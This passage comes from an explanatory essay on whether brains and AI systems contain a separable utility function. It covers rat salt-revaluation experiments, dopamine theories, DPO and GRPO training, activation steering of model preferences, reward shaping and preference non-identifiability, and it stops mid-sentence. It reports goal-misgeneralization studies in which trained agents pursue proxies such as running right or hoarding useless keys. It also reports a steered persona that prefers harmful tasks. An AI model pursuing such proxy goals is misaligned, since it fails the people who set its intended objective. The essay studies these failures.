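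People also reuse whole policies. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tomov and others in which people practised tasks with different rewards and then had one attempt at a new task. They tended to follow whichever practised policy best suited the new rewards, even when a better policy was available. This resembles Barreto and colleagues' method for combining stored successor features.

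Evidence from the brain is more indirect. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Wittkuhn and others. Participants saw animal pictures in an order set by a ring of connections while their brains were scanned. During ten-second pauses, activity in visual and sensorimotor areas ran through the pictures in forward or reverse order, and a successor representation learned from the ring described this pattern well. This suggests that the brain represents which states tend to follow, but participants weren't choosing between rewards during the pauses. It is also uncertain how people learn such predictions. Researchers have usually assumed temporal-difference learning, but Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) point out in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that this assumption has hardly been tested.

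### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In all these experiments, the subjects learned about the new reward by experiencing it or seeing the amount. Salt experiments leave out that step. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Another lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. The twelve rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

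After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt. On its first appearance, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it. They treated the sugar lever and the third lever as they had before. Several days later, when the rats' sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

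Cached values can't explain this, because the lever had always been followed by a disgusting taste. A successor table would still predict that salt follows the lever, but it also needs a list of rewards. If that list comes from experience, its entry for the taste is negative too, and a planner using the same list would also avoid the lever. Dayan and Berridge write that the planner's branching tree had no leaf for nice saltiness, so it had to grow a new one.

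The rats must have predicted the taste separately from how bad it had been, and then evaluated it by what their bodies needed at the time. If a lever predicts 0.9 of a squirt and a squirt is worth −10, the lever is worth −9. When a sodium shortage raises the value of a squirt to 8, the lever's value immediately rises to 7.2.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang and colleagues, 2009) represents the effect of the body with a number κ, which is 1 when the animal's condition is the same as during training. In the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to salt, the motivational value of a cue is

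Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γ · V(s′)

where r is the learned value. If r is −3 and nothing follows, the cue is worth −3 as long as κ is 1, because log 1 is 0. If κ rises to 100, the cue is worth −3 + 4.6 = 1.6. Multiplying r by κ wouldn't work, since a negative number multiplied by a positive one stays negative. But the equation leaves open why κ should rise for the salt lever and not for the other two. For that, the rat needs to know which lever predicts salt, which is Dayan and Berridge's main point.

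A 2009 experiment by Tindell and others gave rats a sound as the cue for salt. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region involved in reward, fired more only when the rats heard the cue while they needed salt. The rats hadn't tasted salt while they needed it, so the firing didn't reflect a remembered pleasure. It also didn't reflect the movements of approaching a lever, because the rats couldn't approach the sound.

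The rats therefore had the rule that makes salt attractive when the body lacks sodium before they needed it, and the rule presumably evolved. This supports Juechems and Summerfield's suggestion that the body's setpoints are more basic than rewards. It is also a problem for Sotala's definition of human values, if we extend it to rats, because salt had never rewarded these rats.

The rats learned nothing new about what the lever leads to, so by the belief test the change was in what they wanted. As with the shopper's appetite for chocolate, one could instead count salt in the two conditions as different outcomes. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) uses salt as an example of an outcome whose usefulness depends on the animal's condition.

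### Two answers from one rat

By contrast, Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier studies, rats newly short of salt often failed to perform actions that had previously earned it until they had tasted salt in that condition. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found a similar pattern with hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Rats trained to press for food while hungry pressed just as much when they were less hungry, unless they had already eaten that food in that state.

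When a rat decides whether to press a lever for food, it apparently uses a stored estimate of how good the food is, which a change in its body doesn't update by itself. But a bodily change can immediately alter how attractive the rat finds a cue. There are exceptions to this distinction, as rats short of salt have sometimes worked harder at a lever closely associated with it. Still, a rat may have one evaluation of salt that makes it approach a cue and another, out of date, that keeps it from working for salt. Whether an observer concludes that the rat wants salt would then depend on which evaluation they considered.

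### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge and colleagues distinguish "wanting" from "liking". "Liking" is the pleasure of having something, which they measure in rats by facial and bodily reactions. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after sugar, and gape after something disgusting. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or a cue for it, which makes an animal notice it, approach it and work for it. Berridge often puts the word in quotation marks to distinguish this pull from wanting in the ordinary sense, as when someone wants a pension.

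Both usually depend on the condition of the body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of food tasting better to the hungry and warmth feeling better to the cold. It credits Frederick Toates with proposing in the 1980s that cues interact with bodily condition in the same way. In the salt experiment, the two occurred together. Over 80% of the rats showed liking reactions to the salt lever, and they also liked the salty solution when the researchers later gave it to them.

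The case for separating wanting from liking therefore rests on other evidence. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed earlier research and tested dopamine-depleted animals. They concluded that dopamine is responsible for how attractive rewards are, not for the pleasure they give or for learning to predict them.

Berridge and Aldridge connect this to four kinds of utility that economists and psychologists distinguish:

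| Kind of utility | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Predicted | how good someone expects an outcome to be |
| Decision | how strongly the outcome influences the choice |
| Experienced | how good the outcome is when it comes |
| Remembered | how good it seems afterwards |

Robinson and Berridge treat wanting as a form of decision utility. An ideal agent's decision utility would match its predicted utility, and its predictions would be right. In an addict, a cue for the drug may raise decision utility far above predicted, experienced and remembered utility. They suggest that people might even want drugs they know will be unpleasant, just as the rats wanted a lever that they had only ever associated with disgustingly salty water. This goes beyond what the rat experiment showed, because the salt really had become pleasant to the rats.

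If such cases occur, wanting passes the control test, because it determines what the addict does. It fails the revision test for an addict who would gladly take a pill to remove the craving. Experienced pleasure is no better as a general account of what people want, because Byrnes's disarmament campaigner refused a drug that promised more pleasure than anything else could.

### What dopamine signals

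In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal the error term in temporal-difference learning, which shrinks as predictions improve. This explains why the neurons in the monkey experiment that Pober cites stopped responding to juice that a light had predicted. On this account, dopamine does not signal how much a brain wants each outcome, though it has often seemed the obvious candidate. A chemical that did would make a person's utility function much easier to find.

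An error signal can't be a utility. In the maze, an agent that finds the cheese unexpectedly has an error of 10 − 0 = 10. Once it has learned the room's value, its error there is 10 − 10 = 0. It still wants the cheese as much as before and goes straight to it, so the error doesn't measure how much the agent wants something.

Dopamine may signal more than errors in predicted reward. Carvalho and colleagues review experiments in which dopamine neurons responded when one reward replaced another of equal value, even though the error in reward alone would be zero. Gardner and others therefore proposed in 2018 that dopamine carries a list of errors, including errors about features such as flavour. Learning successor features requires such a list, with one error for each feature. Stalnaker and others found that groups of dopamine neurons, though not single ones, contained information about which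 reward had arrived. This information faded as the animals got used to the new reward, as an error signal would. It is still unclear how the brain's wiring would deliver each error to the prediction it corrects.

Behaviour could be flexible even if dopamine signalled only errors in reward prediction. Russek and colleagues show that ordinary temporal-difference learning can produce choices that look planned if its input is a row of successor predictions. So evidence that dopamine affects flexible choices doesn't show that dopamine carries out the planning.

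Berridge and Robinson's view is harder to combine with the error account, because they deny that dopamine is needed for learning about reward. Salt experiments have also produced awkward evidence for their view. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the response of dopamine neurons to salt depended on whether rats needed it, much as the incentive salience theory would predict. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, the region most closely linked to wanting, changed how much water the rats drank and not their appetite for salt. Either wanting salt relies on dopamine elsewhere in the brain, or dopamine isn't necessary for every kind of wanting.

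### Does the brain contain a utility?

The revaluation experiments make it unlikely that everything people and rats want is stored as cached values. Both can predict an outcome and separately take account of how good it now is. This is encouraging for anyone who, like June Ku, hopes to infer a person's values from the brain's decision process, because cached values would have merged the prediction with the evaluation.

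But the results don't show that the brain evaluates everything on one scale. In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not compute economic value in most choices. Many neurons, especially in the orbitofrontal cortex, are more active when an animal chooses something it prefers, and researchers usually take this as a sign that these neurons represent value. Hayden and Niv reply that neural activity can vary with value without representing it, and that an animal could instead learn directly which action to take, as policy gradient methods do.

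A policy that ignores outcomes couldn't explain why a rat stops pressing a lever for food pellets that have made it ill. Hayden and Niv's argument still limits what this result shows. The rat could avoid the pellets because they now disgust it, without giving them a number that it could compare with the values of water, warmth and company. A utility function has to rank all these outcomes together, and an experiment with one food and one lever doesn't test whether the rat does that.

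Even where a separate reward term exists, it may not represent what a person ultimately wants. The people in Momennejad and colleagues' experiments learned which pictures and rooms gave the largest rewards, and adjusted quickly when the amounts changed. In the castle, they earned a real bonus in proportion to the rewards they collected. Presumably they wanted the money, or to do well, or to finish the task they had agreed to, rather than a high number in a virtual room for its own sake.

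Suppose the experimenter had announced halfway through that the rewards no longer counted towards the bonus. People who were playing only for money would have stopped caring how large the rewards were, although they had learned only a new fact about what leads to what. The reward term in the best model of their choices therefore fails the belief test, even though it is separate from the predictions of which rooms they will visit. The term describes what counts as a reward in the game, which for these people was only a means to money. To find what they wanted for its own sake, a researcher would have to ask why the rewards mattered to them, and then why the money did.

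## Trained policies that use neither reward nor value when they act

Unlike the people in those experiments, many artificial systems don't take account of rewards when they act. Their developers use rewards, and often value estimates, to train a policy, and then run the policy without either. Language models usually work this way, so reward and value, two of the most obvious candidates for a model's goal, are absent when people use the model.

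### What survives training

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the text so far, its actions are the tokens it could add next, and its policy is the probability it gives to each of them. In actor-critic training, the language model is the actor. A reward model or an automatic check usually scores only the finished answer, while the critic predicts that score from each unfinished answer. If the critic predicts 0.6 and the answer scores 1, the score is 0.4 higher than predicted, and the algorithm makes the answer's tokens more likely.

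Critics are expensive. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the critic is typically another model about as large as the actor, and it is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. The paper proposes *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which does without a critic. The model writes several answers to one question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward, r, with those of the whole group:

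A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question. Suppose 16 of them are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other 48 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage A is 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Every token in an answer gets the same A, so training makes unnecessary steps in a correct answer more likely, along with the steps that mattered.

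The mean of 0.25 is a rough value estimate because it approximates the model's expected reward on that question. But the algorithm calculates a new mean for each question and then discards it. DeepSeek also used GRPO to train a model it released, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

Actor-critic training produces a critic that could be kept after training, but *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reports that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy, and that developers usually don't save or release the critic. The paper suggests keeping it to guide a search through possible continuations, which would make a language model work more like AlphaZero. Without such a search, the policy is the only one of these components in the finished system. Turner's argument that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim is mainly about such policy-only systems.

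### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) were the first to show experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that a trained policy can competently pursue something other than its reward. They used actor-critic training on CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers placed it randomly. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was the same across ten training runs.

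The coin still influenced the agents somewhat, since they missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible. Placing it at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A similar habit was harder to prevent in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. Agents kept heading for the corner even when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around it, unless that region was quite large.

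Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the actor was at least pursuing what the critic valued. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference. They also let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just left of the wall, so an actor pursuing high values would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it and kept going right every time.

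| Component | What it favoured | Role in the finished agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | the coin | none |
| Critic | the spot just before the end wall | none |
| Policy | moving right | makes every choice |

All three agreed throughout training, because the coin, the wall and the right-hand end of the level were in the same place.

In another game, agents used keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening a chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They pursued a means as if it were an end, like Mill's miser. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys they had already collected.

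### Reading a reward out of a policy

A finished language model contains no separate reward function, but there is a way to calculate one from its probabilities. Developers who fine-tune a model commonly reward it for good answers and penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. A constant, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known formula for the policy that strikes the best balance:

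new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers to a prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β · log(new probability / old probability) + β · log Z

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

Suppose β is 0.5, and fine-tuning raises the probability of answer A from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of answer B from 0.2 to 0.05. If we leave out the last term, A's reward is 0.5 × log 2 = 0.35 and B's is 0.5 × log 0.25 = −0.69, a difference of 1.04. Under the standard model of human comparisons, people would then choose A over B about 74% of the time.

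Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relation in reverse. It adjusts the policy's probabilities until the rewards they imply fit the choices people made, without training a separate reward model. The reward function is then only a way of interpreting the policy.

This reward has two problems as a candidate for the model's utility function. It ranks answers to the same prompt but can't compare answers to different prompts, because the formula doesn't determine the prompt term. So we can't tell from the probabilities whether the model would rather write a good poem or a good tax return. The reward also depends on the reference model. If the reference model had given A a probability of 0.8, the same finished model would have a reward of 0.5 × log 0.5 = −0.35 for A, although it would behave identically. The formula measures how training changed the model, and the finished model doesn't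 contain the reference model. That makes it hard for the implied reward to pass the ownership test.

The implied reward can also be high for answers that the model never gives. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to prefer correct routes through a network, meaning those that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the implied reward was higher for a correct route than for a wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet none of the routes the model wrote itself were correct. This is possible because the implied reward measures how much an answer's probability has grown. An answer that has become a hundred times more likely gets a high reward even if its probability has only risen from one in a billion to one in ten million.

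Razin and colleagues also found that implied rewards depend heavily on wording. Training that raises the reward of one answer can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or lower it. Implied rewards were less reliable than separately computed rewards when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, though they did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. A utility function that ranked outcomes would normally give the same score to two answers that differed only in phrasing.

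### The same outputs as action values

A year after the DPO paper, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, interpreted a language model's outputs as action values. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the same formula describes an agent that usually picks the best action but sometimes picks others:

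probability of action a = exp( [Q(a) − V] / β )

In the maze, the action values at Start were 8.1 for turning left and 3.24 for turning right. With β at 2, this formula makes the agent turn left 92% of the time. Someone who knew only β and the 92% could calculate the difference between the action values, about 4.9, but not the values themselves, because adding 100 to both would give the same probabilities.

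The two interpretations fit together. For a single token, the log ratio from DPO satisfies

β · log(new probability / old probability) = r + V(s′) − V(s)

When we sum over a whole answer, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the answer's total reward and a term that depends only on the prompt. For a single token, they don't cancel, so the ratio mixes the token's reward with a prediction of what will follow it. Suppose "left" and "cheese" are two tokens and there is no discounting. A reward of 0 for "left" and 10 for "cheese" leads to the same policy as a reward of 9 for "left" and 1 for "cheese". As with cached values, we therefore can't tell from the policy whether the model values going left for its own sake or only because of the cheese.

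*From r to Q* concludes that a language model is always the optimal action-value function for some reward function. This is weak evidence about goals because it applies even to a network with random weights that produces gibberish. Some reward function makes that gibberish optimal too. More generally, many goals fit any one policy. Calculating a reward or an action value from a model's outputs doesn't show that the model uses either when it chooses its words, so researchers have to examine its internal computations to find out.

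### Value signals inside language models

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers look for a pattern in them that rises and falls with some quantity, such as expected reward. They then apply the control test to the model by removing the pattern, or adding more of it (*steering*), and checking whether the model behaves differently.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind. Meta's Llama 3 70B played a game with two successive left-or-right choices, learning only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. One pattern in its activations correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. When the researchers switched this pattern off, the model earned less and played less like a Q-learner. After reading a random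 walk through a network of places, with no rewards, the model also formed something like a successor representation. By contrast, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) found error signals that could have driven learning within a prompt, but the models didn't use them in producing text.

Other signals estimate how likely the model is to succeed. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou found that less than 1% of the units in a layer are enough to predict whether a model will solve a problem. Setting the most predictive 1% to zero in one layer cut a model's accuracy on mathematics from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, while doing the same to random units left it at 74.6%. The model's recall of facts hardly changed. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the units may just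 have unusually large activations. The experiment also measures ability rather than choice, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model stopped trying.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, came closer to separating the two. They used conversations in which a player must rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. They derived a "value axis" by comparing the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, just before and just after the player satisfied a rule it had discovered. On competition mathematics, steering the model up this axis made it persist with its current approach, and steering it down made it backtrack more often. Correct code also scored higher on the axis than the same code with its lines shuffled. The axis therefore responds to facts about whether an attempt will work,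 which suggests it is a forecast and would fail the belief test.

Jiang and colleagues also used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word from a list. The copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. But that word scored highest on the value axis in only 36% of trials, up from 21%, so most of the new preference must lie outside that axis. Steering the original model up the axis at the preferred word in the user's list didn't make it choose that word more often. Steering with a second pattern, which the researchers think represents how good something is, raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%.

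Reward training seems to make use of signals like these. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes training models in a maze designed to have no emotional associations. Punishment in the maze drew on the models' existing representation of how badly things are going relative to their goals. Steering the models with this representation made them describe themselves negatively. So the reward left a trace in the policy. But an estimate of how well things are going relative to a goal presupposes the goal, so finding the estimate doesn't locate the goal.

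### Steering a model's preferences

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result on the control test. The researchers repeatedly offered a model two tasks, recorded which one it chose, and fitted a utility to each of 6,000 tasks. They then looked for a direction in the activations that predicted these utilities. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, its predictions for new tasks correlated with the utilities at 0.87. When the researchers added this "preference vector" to the activations over one task's text and subtracted it from those over the other's, the probability that the model chose the first task rose to about 0.99. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 0.01, while a random direction had no effect. An earlier account of the work, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had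 reported a shift of only about 17% on borderline tasks.

The vector's scores also depend on the role the model is playing. When Gemma acted as an ordinary assistant, harmless tasks scored 4.5 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt told it to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.2 points higher. The same vector steered the choices of every character tested, so the characters share some of the mechanism that produces their preferences, even where those preferences are opposed.

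In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a similar vector predicted choices even better, but steering with it had no comparable effect. In Gemma, several unrelated directions besides the vector track the preferences. The vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may carry some information about facts.

Gilg and colleagues didn't run the belief test, which would involve giving the model a new fact about a task's consequences. If they told Gemma that the poem it was about to write would help a fraudster, it would probably choose the other task, and the score for writing the poem should fall. They fitted the vector to choices, which depend on expected consequences as well as on what the chooser wants. The vector is therefore more likely to be an action value than a utility.

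*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports another experiment, which gives a reason to doubt that these rankings work like desires. Models did tasks such as essay writing, each linked to an outcome that the model had ranked in either the top or the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged the results. No model produced reliably better work on any of the four tasks when it had ranked the linked outcome highly. A desire for an outcome would normally show in the effort to bring it about. The models may have been doing their best already, or may not have believed that the outcomes depended on their work. If neither is true, their rankings guide choices between outcomes without motivating them to pursue those outcomes.

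### No utility, or one spread through the policy?

One conclusion is that a system like the CoinRun agent has no utility component, because its policy goes directly from the image on the screen to an action without using the reward function or critic. The alternative is that the agent does have a utility, spread through the whole policy. In support of this view, the agent gets past obstacles in levels it has never seen and still ends up on the right, which it couldn't do by repeating a memorised series of moves.

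Langosco and colleagues measure this difference by comparing how probable a path would be for an agent with some goal and for a mechanism that follows fixed rules. In a small grid, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that kept going to where its goal used to be, and 0.07 to one that got lost when its starting point moved. The chess programs that brought their queens out early had no part that was their goal. The method can't show that a policy has such a part, because it uses only behaviour, but it can support the claim that the policy has a goal.

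Saying that the CoinRun agent's utility is spread through its policy adds nothing to saying that it reliably goes right, unless we can change what the agent pursues while leaving its skills intact. Something like this is possible in Gemma, because steering changes which task the model chooses. This favours the view that some language models contain a partly separate evaluation, although that evaluation may also contain predictions.

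A language model can also have something closer to a goal in its prompt. Gilg and colleagues found that adding a sentence such as "you adore cheese" made a model choose tasks involving cheese more often, with no further training. The preference vector's scores changed with the choices. The sentence redirects the model at once, as a new reward function redirects a planner. In this respect the model resembles the forward-backward system, which has behaviours ready for many goals and needs a code to select one. It is debatable whether the sentence passes the ownership test, because the user wrote it but the model has it in its input whenever it acts. The sentence also can't be the whole source of the model's preferences, because Gemma had consistent preferences between tasks before it was given any such sentence.

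## Does knowing the whole algorithm settle which part is the utility?

Researchers can read and change every number in Gemma, yet it is still unclear whether its preference vector represents a utility or an action value. The question should be easier to answer for an agent that stores only a few numbers and moves through a five-room maze. We can look first at this agent's behaviour alone and then at its full program, to see how far a complete description settles which part is its utility.

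### Turning value into reward

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

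In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of extra reward that can't have this effect. Give every state a number, Φ, called its potential. For each step from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that rides in a circle gains potential on one side and loses it on the other, so it gains nothing overall. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding rewards for changes in potential does not change which policies are best.

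The proof takes the Bellman equation for the best action values and subtracts Φ(s) from both sides. In a maze without chance, the result is

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = [R(s) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ · max [Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The first bracket is the shaped reward, so this is the Bellman equation of an agent that receives shaped rewards and has action values of Q − Φ. Shaping lowers the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, and the best action stays the best.

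Any function of the state can serve as the potential, including the optimal value function. With that choice, the potentials in the maze are 8.1 for Start, 9 for Left, 3.6 for Right, 10 for Cheese, 4 for Water and 0 for the end of the run.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Left | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 |
| Start to Right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 3.6 − 8.1 = −4.86 |
| Left to Cheese | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
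| Right to Water | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0 |
| Cheese to end | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Water to end | 4 | 4 + 0 − 4 = 0 |

The cheese and the water no longer bring any reward. The only step that matters is the right turn at Start, which has a reward of −4.86. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 0 with −4.86 and turns left, as a far-sighted agent would under the original rewards to reach the cheese. The reward now contains the information that was in the value function. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that with these potentials every optimal action has a shaped reward of zero, so the same happens in any environment.

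A designer has to know the optimal values before using them as potentials. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls this circular, because the designer needs the solution to help the agent find it. In practice, designers use a rough estimate, such as the distance to the goal. Selecting reward functions by fitness can also supply information about value. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the fittest reward function penalised thirst, and so had the usefulness of water built into it.

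### What shaping leaves unchanged

Suppose a builder now swaps the far ends of the passages, but the potentials stay the same. The one-step agent still turns left and ends up at the water. A far-sighted agent with the shaped rewards turns right and reaches the cheese. Its reward is now 0.9 × 4 − 9 = −5.4 for going from Left to Water and 0.9 × 10 − 3.6 = 5.4 for going from Right to Cheese. Turning left is therefore worth 0 − 0.9 × 5.4 = −4.86, and turning right is worth −4.86 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 0. A far-sighted agent with the original rewards also turns right.

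Rearranging the corridors therefore identifies the one-step agent, but it cannot tell the two far-sighted agents apart, because the theorem holds for every layout. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential-based shaping is the only addition to the rewards with this guarantee. Within one known maze, more changes to the rewards would leave behaviour the same. For example, the penalty for turning right could be 1 instead of 4.86. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same. If a door led to cheese half the time and to water otherwise, a reward of 7 for either would give the same expected reward as 10 for cheese and 4 for water.

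The two far-sighted agents have the same utility function if an outcome is a whole run. Over a whole run, the potentials cancel, except for the potential of the room where the run began. Both returns therefore fall by 8.1, from 8.1 to 0 for the cheese and from 3.24 to −4.86 for the water. In decision theory, two utility functions that differ by a constant are equivalent.

The original and shaped rewards differ in where in the run the agent gains or loses reward. Under the original rewards it gains some at the cheese, while under the shaped rewards it gains none there but loses some when it turns right. Behaviour can therefore reveal how a far-sighted agent ranks whole runs without revealing which rooms it values for their own sake.

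*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves a related result about agents that are still learning. One Q-learner starts with all its action values at 0 and receives shaped rewards. Another receives the original rewards, but its action values in each state start at that state's potential. Suppose both use a step size of 0.5 and turn right first. The shaped learner's value for that turn starts at 0 and moves halfway to −4.86, reaching −2.43. The other learner's value starts at 8.1 and moves halfway to 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, reaching 5.67. Both values have fallen by 2.43, so both learners now prefer left by that amount.

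Wiewiora proves that the changes always match if the two learners have the same experiences. If their choices also depend only on the differences between action values, as they do under nearly all the usual rules, the learners will choose each action with the same probability at every stage of learning. Yet the 8.1 for Start is part of the reward in one program and part of the stored values in the other.

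### Every reward fits every behaviour

So far, the far-sighted agents have chosen well. People often don't, and anyone trying to infer what they want has to allow for their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a reward function into a policy the *planner*. It includes all of a person's skill, errors and biases. A planner p and a reward function R fit an agent's policy π if

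p(R) = π

Suppose an observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function still fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces this policy anyway. Here are five pairs that fit an agent that always turns left at Start:

| Planner | Reward function | What the agent is like |
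|---|---|---|
| Maximises the return | Cheese 10, Water 4 | Likes cheese and plans well |
| Turns left whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Maximises the immediate reward | 1 for turning left, 0 for turning right | Wants to turn left |
| Minimises the immediate reward | −1 for turning left, 0 for turning right | Hates turning left and always does what it hates |
| Minimises the return | Cheese −10, Water −4 | Hates cheese and plans as badly as possible |

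The three pairs in the middle are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. They can be built for any policy, and their reward functions contain no information beyond the policy itself. Watching the agent in more mazes wouldn't exclude them, since the observer already knows what the agent would do there.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such pairs to rival theories in physics that make identical predictions. Suppose someone claims that angels push every particle exactly where general relativity predicts it will go. No observation could refute this, but the choice of theory doesn't matter to an engineer, who gets the same results with either. The choice does matter with preferences, because someone who wants to help the agent in the maze would bring it cheese if the first row is right and take the cheese away if the last row is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite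 a theorem by Everitt and others which implies that a helper with no idea which reward function is right can't rule out a large loss. Whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the loss from the worst possible mistake.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the policy can be used to compute that policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so their programs are at most slightly longer than the simplest pair's. Similarly, turning "likes cheese and plans well" into "hates cheese and plans as badly as possible" takes only two minus signs.

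The shortest description of all a chess engine's moves is probably something like its own program, a search combined with terminal scores. Preferring short descriptions may therefore help an observer find the program, but it doesn't require the observer to divide the program into a planner and a reward. The pair that treats the entire program as the planner, terminal scores included, and sets the reward to zero is just as short.

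Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for people, a reasonable pair is much more complicated than a degenerate one, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A researcher would need to know how far to correct each price to work out what the goods were really worth to someone. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and changing the order of questions can alter how people describe their own values. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, and it is less plausible for a simple agent whose programmer wrote the reward function in one short table, though the theorem about degenerate pairs still applies to such an agent.

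Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. If we count running time, the zero-reward pair is still simple, because its planner just runs the policy. Requiring a simple reward function also favours that pair, and requiring a simple planner favours the agent that wants to turn left. We could design a programming language in which the right pair has the shortest code, but we would first have to decide which pair is right.

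Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what someone wants and when they are being irrational, so people must share such assumptions.

### Alice's poker hand

These results concern behaviour, so it is natural to look inside the agent next. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this in an appendix about a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. He has been playing very confidently. Alice decides to call, meaning she stays in the hand and the better cards win.

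She may want the money. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, but either could lead her to call:

- In one version of her algorithm, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above a half.
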